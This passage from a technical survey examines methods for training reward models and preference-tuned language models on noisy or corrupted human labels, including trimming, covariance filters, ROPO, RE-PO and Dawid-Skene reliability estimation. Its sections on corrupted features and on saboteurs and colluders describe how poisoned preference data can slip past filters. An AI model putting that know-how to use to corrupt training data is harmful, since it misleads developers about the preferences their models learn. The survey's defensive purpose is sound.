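1. Set all reward coefficients to zero.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)n comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current rewards.
3. Refit the rewards to those comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a limit on the size of the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly improves.

A comparison removed in one round can return in the next. In the first round every label has a probability of 50%, so the choice of which comparisons to remove is arbitrary.

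Neither step can make the fit worse, so the algorithm always stops. But it may stop at a stationary point that isn't the best solution, because each step finds the best answer only with the other half of the problem held fixed. Suppose 100 votes split 55–45 for A and the analyst trims 20. If the current fit favours A, the algorithm drops 20 votes for B, which leaves 55–25 and a gap of 0.79. If the current fit favours B, it drops 20 votes for A, which leaves 35–45 and a gap of −0.25. That gap still favours B, so the next round drops votes for A again. The first solution has the higher likelihood, but the algorithm can't reach it from the second.

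### What trimming does to honest data

In the 90–10 pair, trimming five labels removes five votes for B and raises the gap from 2.20 to 2.89, the same bias as counting each vote for B as half a vote. Trimming ten removes all the votes for B, and the gap grows to the limit set on the coefficients.

The bias is uneven when the dataset contains several pairs. Suppose honest annotators vote 100 times on each of three pairs and split 60–40, 90–10 and 99–1. Trimming the 15 least probable votes (5% of the 300) removes the one minority vote on the 99–1 pair, all ten on the 90–10 pair and four on the 60–40 pair. The estimated gaps for the 99–1 and 90–10 pairs become infinite, while the gap for the 60–40 pair grows only from 0.41 to 0.51. Random errors would have been spread equally across the three pairs.

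As with R3M's cap, this error can offset the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. If 10% of labels flip in the 90–10 pair, the record becomes 82–18. Trimming ten comparisons then gives a gap of 2.33, which is close to the true gap, but only by coincidence for this pair and trimming share.

### What Awasthi and colleagues proved

Awasthi and colleagues analysed the algorithm for generalized linear models, a family in which the distribution of the outcome depends on a weighted sum of features. Logistic regression belongs to it. They assume strong contamination of a share ε of the labels, while the features stay intact and must not have heavy tails. For logistic regression, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

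ε log(1/ε).

No method can achieve an error below order ε, so the algorithm is nearly optimal. Ignoring the unstated constant, the bound is 0.046 at 1% contamination and 0.23 at 10%. Some earlier efficient methods for generalized linear models had errors of order √ε, or 0.1 at 1% contamination, though under weaker assumptions about the features.

The proof shows that every stationary point is close to the truth, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the best one. A wrong label can survive trimming only if it is at least as probable as the honest labels that the algorithm dropped in its place, because otherwise swapping them would improve the fit. In a large honest sample, no small subset of labels can be too improbable in total, which limits how improbable the surviving wrong labels can be.

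However, an estimate can be close to the true value and still rank the answers in the wrong order. In the 55–45 example, the bad stopping point has a gap of −0.25, while the true gap is 0.20. That error is modest for 20% trimming, but it puts the wrong answer first. The theorem also holds only when ε is below some small constant, and it requires a sample of order d/ε² for d features. With 4,096 features, as in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 410,000 comparisons at 10% contamination and 41 million at 1%, again leaving out a constant.

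### Corrupted features

Trimming scores each comparison by how probable its label is under the fitted model, but the comparison has also influenced that fit. A comparison with extreme features can shift the fit so much that its own label looks plausible.

In the earlier one-feature example, 100 comparisons differ by one unit, and A wins 90 of them. If the added bad comparison differs by 20 units, maximum likelihood gives a coefficient of 0.85. The bad label then has a probability of about 4 in 100 million, so trimming removes it first. If the bad comparison differs by 100 units, the coefficient is −0.004. The bad label then has a probability of 60%, while each vote for B has a probability slightly above 50% and each vote for A slightly below. Trimming five comparisons therefore removes five votes for A. The next fit gives a coefficient of −0.005, and the algorithm stops with the bad comparison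 still in the data.

Bad comparisons can also differ in a feature that hardly varies in the clean data. If their labels all favour more of that feature, the fitted model assigns it a large reward, which makes all the bad labels highly probable under the model. Mandal and colleagues accordingly note that the alternating algorithm works only when the corruption is limited to the labels.

The remedy is to examine the features before the labels. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors developed a family of filters that use the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in every direction. A filter finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is higher than uncorrupted data would produce, the filter removes the points furthest out in that direction, recomputes the covariance and repeats. In the example above, the bad comparison raises the mean squared feature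 difference from 1 to 100, so a filter would find it immediately.

When there are many features, suspect comparisons are easier to find by checking the variance along different directions than by measuring each comparison's distance from the centre. Suppose 4,096 independent features each follow a bell curve with variance 1, and 1% of the comparisons are shifted by five units in one common direction. An unshifted comparison lies about 64 units from the centre, give or take 0.7, and a shifted one lies at about 64.2, so its distance does not look unusual. Along the common direction, though, the shifted comparisons raise the variance from 1 to about 1.25, and they are centred five standard deviations from the rest.

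The filter needs a lot of data to find this direction among thousands. In a sample of 50,000 honest comparisons with these features, chance alone makes the largest variance about 1.65, which hides the excess. With five million comparisons, that figure falls to 1.06.

Filtering also requires knowing how much variance honest data should have. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the covariance of the honest data. Mandal and colleagues estimate it robustly from one third of the data and use the estimate to rescale the features in another third, so that every direction should have variance 1. They then filter the rescaled comparisons, fit the rewards by trimming, and use the result to derive guarantees for the trained policy.

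These methods assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. In a language model, the features are the network's activations, which change at every training step. A filter run before training uses the starting model's features, and a comparison that looks ordinary then may have high leverage later. Filtering again during training doesn't solve this, because the bad comparisons have already influenced the features. Honestly labeled comparisons on rare subjects can also create excess variance, and the filter then removes them. A developer could freeze the network and fit only its last layer, but the reward model would be less flexible. Mandal and colleagues call extending their methods beyond linear models quite challenging, and they tested them only in a simulated grid world.

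### Small losses in robotics

Practical filters for neural networks mostly ignore the features and select comparisons by their loss. Like FA-DPO, they rely on networks learning general patterns before fitting individual errors, so a label with a large loss early in training is suspect.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies filtering to robots that learn a reward from preferences between movement clips. It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, reverses those whose loss is above an upper one, and ignores the rest.

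The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives it a probability of at least exp(−ρ). The reversed label then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least about

−ln ρ + ρ/2.

For ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and reversed labels have losses of at least 2.35, so a threshold between these values separates them perfectly. RIME estimates ρ from the comparisons it currently classifies as correctly labelled. It also adds a tolerance, which shrinks over time, because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns and unfamiliar clips may have large losses even when their labels are right.

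The argument fails under the Bradley-Terry model. In the 90–10 pair, an honest vote for B has a loss of 2.30 even when the rewards are exactly right. With ρ = 2.30, the bound guarantees only that a reversed label has a loss of at least 0.105, so the loss ranges for honest and reversed labels overlap almost completely. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing with B-Pref's mistaken teacher, whose only errors are random flips. Reversing a label also does more damage than dropping it if the label was an honest vote for the lower-reward option.

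Early selection mistakes accumulate because the model that makes the next selection is trained on them. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues give the reward model a warm start. Before any preferences arrive, the robot earns a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict that bonus. On two walking tasks with 30% of the preferences wrong, the warm start reduced the drop in performance when training on preferences began and sped up the recovery. But the bonus provides little information about what a person would prefer, so the warm start may help more by keeping training stable than by identifying wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME outperformed earlier methods on noisy labels across six manipulation and walking tasks.

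### Filtering with a noise-tolerant loss

Liang and colleagues' ROPO applies trimming to language models by alternating between training the model and dropping the 20% of comparisons with the largest losses. It differs from trimmed maximum likelihood mainly in its loss, which combines the DPO loss with the symmetric sigmoid loss and gives the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight. The gradient weight falls from about 1 at a reward gap of zero to 0.59 at −2 and 0.26 at −6. It levels off at 0.25, so the loss doesn't fully redescend.

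Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss does not reliably show which labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 30% of labels are flipped. By the flip formula, plain DPO converges to a probability of 54% for A, so labels for A and B end up with nearly the same loss. If the model's prediction is still more than four percentage points from 54%, the two losses may be in the wrong order. The sigmoid loss pushes the prediction for A towards 100%, so the prediction can be off by up to 50 points before the order reverses.

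In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with some labels artificially flipped, the fifth of comparisons with the largest ROPO loss contained 60% flipped labels, compared with about 34% for the DPO loss. Dropping that fifth under ROPO would therefore still remove many comparisons whose labels nobody had flipped. The larger margin also has a drawback. If 40% of people honestly prefer B to A, a model that gives A a nearly 100% chance of being preferred treats their labels as errors.

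ROPO replaces some of the comparisons it discards. For each discarded comparison, the model writes new answers to the prompt and pairs them with the two original answers. ROPO labels the original answer as better in every pair, then adds the pair with the smallest loss to the dataset. No annotator sees these pairs, and choosing the smallest loss selects labels that already match the model's own ranking.

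On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated the output of Mistral-7B trained with ROPO above the dataset's preferred summaries 79.0% of the time with no added label flips and 75.8% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. With plain DPO, the win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. The next table shows what each part of ROPO contributed when the same model was trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
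|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new comparisons | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the table shows that changing the loss adds 3.7 points to the win rate and filtering adds 1.7. These results don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that filtering is the most effective part of the method. The test has about 800 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is a little over one point, and the gain from filtering may be due to chance.

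### A budget for violated labels

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) proposes a method that tolerates wrong labels without choosing which ones to delete. It fine-tunes diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that generate a movement by refining random noise over several steps.

RoDiF starts from a geometric picture of learning, in which each comparison divides the space of possible policies in two and the learner keeps the side that agrees with the label. If all labels are right, the policy that people want always remains, but a single wrong label removes it. RoDiF therefore keeps every policy that agrees with at least a share 1 − γ of the labels, where γ is the largest share assumed to be wrong. With three labels and at most one error, for example, it keeps policies that agree with at least two.

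In this setting, an honest upset counts as a violation, just as an error does, so the budget γ must cover both. In the earlier Bradley-Terry simulation, 33.6% of honest labels were upsets, so γ would have to exceed one third even with no errors.

A sharp cut gives no gradient, so the practical version replaces each yes-or-no vote with σ(z), apart from a scaling constant. Its loss is

−log σ(sum of σ(z) over all comparisons − (1 − γ)N).

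This loss falls whenever the sum of σ(z) rises, so minimising it is the same as minimising the symmetric sigmoid loss, whatever the value of γ. The budget changes only the size of the gradient, which shrinks once the votes exceed the required number, so γ works as a stopping rule. This is also why γ = 0.8 worked badly in the tests. At the start, all reward gaps are zero and every comparison contributes half a vote, which already exceeds the required 20%, so the policy hardly trains. Vatsa and colleagues attribute the result to excessive caution that discards valid data.

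The RoDiF paper tested its method on five simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way, such as passing an obstacle on the left.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
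| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Standard DPO did about as well without flips, but its performance fell more as the flips increased. On the first two tasks, the researchers set γ according to the flip rate they had chosen, which a developer wouldn't know. On the other three, they used 0.45. Correct comparisons could also easily outweigh the flipped ones, because the researchers paired every preferred movement with every other one, so each movement appeared in many comparisons.

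### Cleaning a dataset before training

Fujisawa and colleagues use Hölder-DPO, their redescending method, to clean data for other methods. They train a model with it, rank all labels by their probability under that model, and estimate what fraction of the labels are contaminated. They then remove that fraction, starting with the least probable labels.

Their estimate needs no clean data. If s is the model's probability for a recorded label, the formula at the default setting γ = 2 (a tuning parameter of the loss, unrelated to RoDiF's budget) simplifies to

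1 − (average of s) × (average of s²) / (average of s³).

When the model predicts every comparison with probability 0 or 1, s is 1 for labels that match its predictions and 0 for the others, so the estimate is the share of labels that don't match. This counts honest votes for the lower-reward response as contamination. If 100 honest votes split 90–10, the contamination rate is zero, but the estimate is 8.8% at the true reward gap and approaches 10% as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

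The researchers had flipped 40% of the labels in the film-review experiment, so they could check the cleaning against the true labels. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Setting γ | Estimated contamination | Share of removed labels that were flipped | Flipped share of the remaining labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64% | 32% |
| 2 (default) | 23.7% | 93% | 24% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83% | 10% |
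| 8 | 43.8% | 79% | 10% |

At the default setting, nearly all the removed labels were wrong, but almost a quarter of the remaining ones were wrong too. Choosing the best setting requires knowing the true flip rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues then turned to Anthropic's dialogue data, without adding any flipped labels. Using Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, they estimated that about 25% of the comparisons were mislabeled. After they removed the suspect comparisons, every method had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. The researchers expected this, because a robust loss helps less once most of the errors are gone.

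The experiment supports removing these comparisons but doesn't establish that 25% of the labels were wrong. The researchers read some of the removed examples and often found that both answers had helped with a harmful request, so neither was good. Removing genuine preferences for the answer with the lower reward also widens the reward gaps, which pushes the trained model further from the reference model and may by itself raise the win rate.

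### When a model judges its own training labels

All these filters use a model to judge the labels it learned from. This can fail when a flexible model memorises a wrong label, fitting it so closely that the label looks probable. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the DPO losses of flipped and unflipped labels became harder to tell apart as training went on.

The second is self-confirmation. In the earlier example of a fluent answer with an error that most annotators overlook, only 42 of 100 votes favour the correct answer. If the filter removes the 20 least probable labels, all 20 are correct votes. That leaves 22 votes for the correct answer and 58 against it, and the gap grows from −0.32 to −0.97. The filter has made the data worse, but they look cleaner because the share of labels that agree with the model rises from 58% to 73%.

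Held-out judging keeps a model from judging labels it has memorised. The analyst splits the data into parts and judges each part with a model trained only on the others. In the one-feature example, the model trained without the bad comparison has a coefficient of 2.20 and gives the bad label a probability of practically zero, even at a difference of 100 units. But if the data contain two such comparisons in different parts, each distorts the model that judges the other, and neither is removed. Statisticians call this masking. Held-out judging doesn't help with the fluent error either, because annotators make the same mistake in every part.

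Held-out labels are also of limited use for choosing how much to trim. Accuracy on them doesn't reflect the size of the reward gaps, which is also a problem when tuning the flip rate. Logistic loss is sensitive to gap size, but if the held-out labels contain flips, it tends to be lower for the shrunken gap than for the true one.

Repeated labels add information that doesn't come from the model. A developer can draw random samples of the removed and the kept comparisons and have new annotators label them without seeing the old labels. If only 10% of the new votes support the removed labels, the filter is removing labels that most people reject. If about half do, it is mostly removing comparisons on which people are evenly split. A sample of 400 comparisons with one new vote each estimates this share with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so the check costs far less than relabelling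 the dataset. For the fluent error, the new annotators need to be experts or have more time, because another ordinary annotator would probably miss it too.

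## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong, but a developer can judge an annotator's reliability from many labels. If one person contradicts the others unusually often, the developer can give less weight to all of that person's labels, including those on comparisons that nobody else checked. The methods below assume that annotators err independently of one another. They can allow for someone who gives the wrong answer most of the time, even on purpose, but not for people who coordinate their answers.

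### Guessing the answers and the accuracies together

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. With the true answers, we could count each observer's mistakes. With the error rates, we could work out the most probable answers. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two problems:

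1. Guess the true answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the guesses.
3. Recompute the probability of each possible answer, giving accurate annotators more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting a match with an 80% probable answer as 0.8 of a match.

The full model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. With two possible answers and a single accuracy p per person, each vote in step 3 adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of an answer or subtracts it. Annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0. If the first annotator votes for A and the others vote for B, the log-odds of A are 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, so A is the right answer with probability 79%. A simple majority of these three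 is right 80% of the time, less often than the first annotator alone, who is right 90% of the time. It would take three annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 to outvote the first.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that these weights are optimal when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent. In practice, EM has to estimate the accuracies. Suppose three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% label an unlimited number of comparisons. They match the majority 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. Using these rates as accuracy estimates overestimates the weaker two, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Another round of EM gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and the estimates then slowly approach the true values, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow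 but sure".

### What makes accuracies identifiable

We can recover these accuracies without EM, from how often the annotators agree. If two annotators have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The three pairs of annotators above agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, so the products on the right are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first annotator and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ is 0.9 or 0.1, and each value determines the other two accuracies.

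Two annotators aren't enough to estimate how accurate each one is, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* uses this argument to recommend three observers instead of two. Three are enough only if none of them guesses at random. In the earlier trio, the annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 agrees with everyone half the time, so those agreement rates give no information about the other two annotators.

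The square root leaves two solutions because, as with a single flip rate, reversing every answer and every accuracy fits the data equally well. Analysts therefore assume that annotators are better than chance on average. The formula also requires annotators to have independent errors and overlapping assignments. Even these conditions may not be enough for more complicated models. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether accuracies remain identifiable when the model gives each question its own difficulty.

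### Adding accuracies to the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every question has one true answer, so it counts genuine disagreement as error. An annotator who always reports their real preference would be 90% accurate on pairs that split people 90–10 but only 60% accurate on pairs that split them 60–40, so anyone assigned the closer pairs looks careless.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoided this with Crowd-BT, which gives annotator k an accuracy η_k within the Bradley-Terry model. If s is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded preference, the probability that annotator k reports it is

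η_k s + (1 − η_k)(1 − s).

With e_k = 1 − η_k, this equals e_k + (1 − 2e_k)s, so Crowd-BT is the noisy-label likelihood with one flip rate per annotator. As in FA-DPO, labels with an estimated accuracy of one half have no effect on the rewards, and labels from an annotator who is nearly always wrong count as evidence for the opposite preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an annotator who judges carefully some of the time and otherwise picks at random, which is the same model for accuracies above one half.

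Crowd-BT estimates annotators' relative reliability more dependably than the reliability of any one annotator. Suppose two people label many pairs of the same kind, and one picks the better answer 82% of the time and the other 74%. Their flip rates could be 10% and 20% if the better answer would be picked 90% of the time without flips, or 0% and 12.5% if it would be picked 82% of the time. In both cases, the second person's chance of not flipping a label exceeds one half by three quarters as much as the first's. Their actual flip rates are as hard to determine as a flip rate for the whole dataset.

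Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who compared 100 items, with 400 pairs labelled ten times each. The table shows the share of all item pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Average accuracy of annotators | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from a test on five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
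| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, most annotators are worse than chance, and Crowd-BT finds the reversed solution with high confidence. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers is enough to correct this. When average accuracy is 50%, many individuals are still well above or below one half, so their labels are informative. But the labels fit the right direction and its reverse equally well, and the good result at 50% is probably partly luck.

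Annotators can overlap even when each pair gets only one label. With 100 items and 4,000 labels, Crowd-BT ranked 95.5% of item pairs correctly when each label went to a different pair, compared with 79.3% when 200 pairs got twenty labels each. In the first case, each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, so annotators who never labelled the same pair still judged the same items. Language-model data rarely have this structure, because most answers are written for one prompt and compared once or a few times. One annotator's labels then provide information about another's only through features that the reward model shares between prompts.

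### What public preference data record

Anthropic's HH-RLHF release contains one chosen and one rejected text per comparison and doesn't identify the annotator. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two widely used training sets built from UltraFeedback prompts also lack annotator information. A subset of HelpSteer2 has several labels per comparison but doesn't identify the annotators. MultiPref has several labels per comparison and identifies its annotators, with 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of public datasets with several labels per comparison as a limitation.

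When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, researchers have made assumptions about who gave each label. For the UltraFeedback sets, Cao and colleagues assumed that a single annotator supplied every label, which reduces the method to one flip rate estimated during training. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as a separate annotator, as if the same person had always given the first label. The six positions got reliability scores between 0.48 and 0.70, but these differences may reflect how the labels were ordered, or which comparisons received extra labels, rather than differences between annotators.

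Even when annotators can be identified, many contribute too few labels for a precise estimate of their reliability. For someone who is right 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of 10 percentage points, even if we know every true answer. In MultiPref, most reliability scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues traced the scores below 0.4 mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons.

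A prior reduces this problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards a typical value. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), an emotion recognition benchmark, uses a prior that at full strength is equivalent to twelve earlier labels, ten of them correct. An annotator with one correct label out of three would have an estimated accuracy of 11/15, or 73%, instead of 33%. The benchmark's documentation describes such figures as model estimates, not independent measurements of accuracy.

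### Annotator identity in language-model training

RE-PO applies Crowd-BT's likelihood to DPO. At each step it computes the probability w that each recorded label is correct, given the language model's current preference and the annotator's estimated accuracy. It then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, and moves its estimate of the annotator's accuracy towards the average w of their labels.

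Suppose the language model gives a recorded label a probability of s = 0.1. If the annotator's accuracy is 90%, w is 50%. If it is 60%, w is 14%. The two training terms partly cancel, leaving a gradient weight of w − s, which is 0.40 at 90% accuracy and 0.04 at 60%. Plain DPO would give both labels a weight of 0.90. Because w − s is positive whenever the estimated accuracy exceeds one half, a low w then weakens the label's influence without reversing it, contrary to Cao and colleagues' claim that it turns training towards the opposite label.

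The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, after a correction for length.

| Training data | Accuracies estimated | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-based | One for the whole dataset | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback-based | One for the whole dataset | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | One per annotator | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
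| MultiPref | One per annotator | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The gains are about as large without annotator identities as with them, so they don't show that knowing who gave each label helped. A run on MultiPref with one accuracy shared by all annotators would have tested that. The largest gain also depends on the accuracy assumed at the start. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% when that was 0.9, but only about 31% when it was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

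Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated accuracies converge to the true ones if the language model already matches the true preferences. Neither their proof nor Xu and colleagues' theorem for FA-DPO covers a model that starts out wrong.

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, stays closer to Dawid and Skene. It allows the true answer to be A, B or a tie, runs EM, and discards the comparisons it classifies as ties. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split has a weight of 0.51.

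On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B to 38.3%, from 35.6% for DPO trained on an unweighted vote. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from the EM step. That step also removed more comparisons as ties (29%, compared with 12% under the unweighted vote), so the gain may come largely from dropping close calls. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the comparisons on which annotators had reported the least confidence, which gave only 36.1%. Removing those with the narrowest votes would have been a closer control.

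They also argue that RGPO doesn't penalise annotators who happen to get ambiguous comparisons. The tie category may absorb some of these comparisons. For the rest, the model can't adjust for difficulty, because it assumes that an annotator errs at the same rate on easy and hard comparisons.

### When weighting beats a majority vote

Reliability weights help most when a few good annotators work among many poor ones. If three annotators who are 90% accurate vote alongside 17 who guess, a simple majority of all 20 is right about 71% of the time, while a majority of the three is right 97% of the time. When accuracies are similar, weighting may change nothing. In the trio with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so any two annotators still outvote the third.

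Crowd-BT improved only slightly on plain Bradley-Terry in Chen and colleagues' test with real people. They asked 624 crowdworkers which of two passages was harder to read and compared the resulting ranking of 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 66.9%, because it treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. Most of these annotators were already good. Under Crowd-BT's estimates, about half were perfect, and for a perfect annotator the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood, which has no protection against an occasional mistake.

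Weighting votes can also reduce accuracy on some types of question. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of question, in which Dawid and Skene's method gives most of the weight to people who are expert in only one. Suppose 80% of comparisons concern code and 20% medicine. A programmer is right 95% of the time on code and guesses on medicine, for an overall accuracy of 86%. Two doctors are each right 65% of the time on code and 90% on medicine, or 70% overall. If the developer weights votes by overall accuracy, the programmer has a weight of 1.82 and the doctors have 1.69 together, so the programmer's vote always decides the result. Compared with a simple majority, accuracy on code rises from 85% to 95%, but accuracy on medicine falls from 90% to 50%. Estimating each person's accuracy separately for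 each subject would fix this, but each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

### When annotators share a bias

All these methods infer accuracy from agreement, directly or through the fitted rewards, so they can't distinguish annotators who are right from annotators who are wrong in the same way. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer answer, which is better in 60% of comparisons, and a third judges carefully and is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree with each other, and the careful annotator agrees with them 58% of the time. The agreement formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for each of the first two and 58% for the careful annotator.

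Adding two more careful annotators doesn't fully solve the problem. With three careful people and two who go by length, the solution in which the longer answer is always right still has the highest likelihood, because no other solution explains why those two never disagree. EM started from the majority vote moves towards the correct solution, but only because it stops at a local maximum with a lower likelihood. Crowd-BT and RE-PO have the same ambiguity. If enough annotators favour length, the fitted reward is higher for longer answers, and the people who share the habit look reliable. Annotators can produce this pattern deliberately by colluding, or without making any mistake if they share a taste.

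Language models used as judges can make strongly dependent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on questions with known answers and found that together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models share much of their training data, so the figure may not apply to people. But an analyst who assumes independence would be far too confident in a unanimous vote from either models or people.

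*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by whether they give the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order. This catches guessing and doesn't require different annotators to label the same items. It doesn't reveal a bias that annotators share, because someone who always picks the longer answer, for example, would pass all three checks.

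Comparisons with known answers can expose the bias if they include enough cases in which the shorter response is better. On those, the two annotators who go by length would score zero. But the people who write the answer key must not share the bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if they do, estimates based on the key are wrong and the results don't reveal the error. Its proposed correction is still unproven in practice, because every real panel of judges in the study failed the test of the correction's assumptions. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, and updates both estimates as new judgements arrive, so a unanimous vote doesn't automatically count as evidence that the label is right.

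## Adversarial and strategic annotators

Reliability estimation can handle careless annotators because their mistakes don't depend on how the developer will use the labels. But annotators who want to change the fitted rewards can tailor their wrong labels to the method. The harm they do depends on which of the method's assumptions they break.

| Annotator | Behaviour | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
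| Random spammer | Clicks without reading | None, given enough labels to notice |
| Lone saboteur | Reverses their real preference everywhere | That each person beats chance, which matters little if most others do |
| Colluding group | Gives the same false answers | That people err independently |
| Group targeting one topic | Labels honestly except on that topic | That a person's error rate is the same on all comparisons |
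| Strategic annotator | Exaggerates a sincere preference | That labels reflect real preferences, whatever the developer does with them |

Under the reliability weights described earlier, the spammer's votes have no effect and the saboteur's count as evidence for the other answer. Saboteurs who know this will label most comparisons honestly and lie only on those that matter to their goal. Colluders look more accurate than honest annotators, as did the people who always chose the longer answer.

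Strategic annotators are the hardest to notice because they can exaggerate a preference without any single label misstating which output they like better. An annotator whose true reward gap between A and B is 2.4 would choose A 92% of the time if they answered honestly. Always choosing A implies an infinite gap. If most people also prefer A, Dawid and Skene's method even rates the strategic annotator as more accurate than an honest one.

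### One estimate per person

A developer can limit any one annotator's influence without judging who is reliable. The simplest way is to fit a separate reward gap to each annotator's labels and take the median of those gaps.

Suppose seven honest annotators imply gaps of 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4 between A and B, and three adversaries report −50. The mean of the honest reports is 2.0. The mean of all ten is −13.6, while the median is 1.85. If the adversaries reported +50 instead, the median would rise only to 2.15. The median also resists exaggeration. Among the seven honest annotators alone, if the one at 2.4 reports 24, the mean rises from 2.0 to 5.1 and the median stays at 2.0.

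Averaging separate estimates for each person is worse than fitting one model to everyone's pooled labels. If everyone labels equally often and the adversaries always choose B, the pooled fit gives a gap of 0.47, because three adversaries out of ten people can only lower A's share from 88% to 61%. With separate fits, one person's limited number of votes can produce an arbitrarily large estimate, which can shift the mean by any amount.

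The median of per-person estimates can also protect close pairs, where adversaries can easily overturn a pooled vote. If honest people each choose A over B 55% of the time, three adversaries in ten annotators reverse the pooled result. The honest people's estimates of the gap between A and B still lie near 0.20 in log-odds, and so does the median. Estimating each gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels per person. The median doesn't protect the pair if 55% of honest people firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B, because a few adversaries can then move it from one group's estimates to the other's.

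With few labels per person, the median can fail even when everyone is honest. Someone with a true gap of 2.0 has a 53% chance of choosing A five times out of five, which gives an infinite estimate. In a large group of such people with five labels each, the median is therefore infinite too. Developers can avoid this by capping the estimates, but the result then depends heavily on the cap.

### Why one half is the limit, and what is possible beyond it

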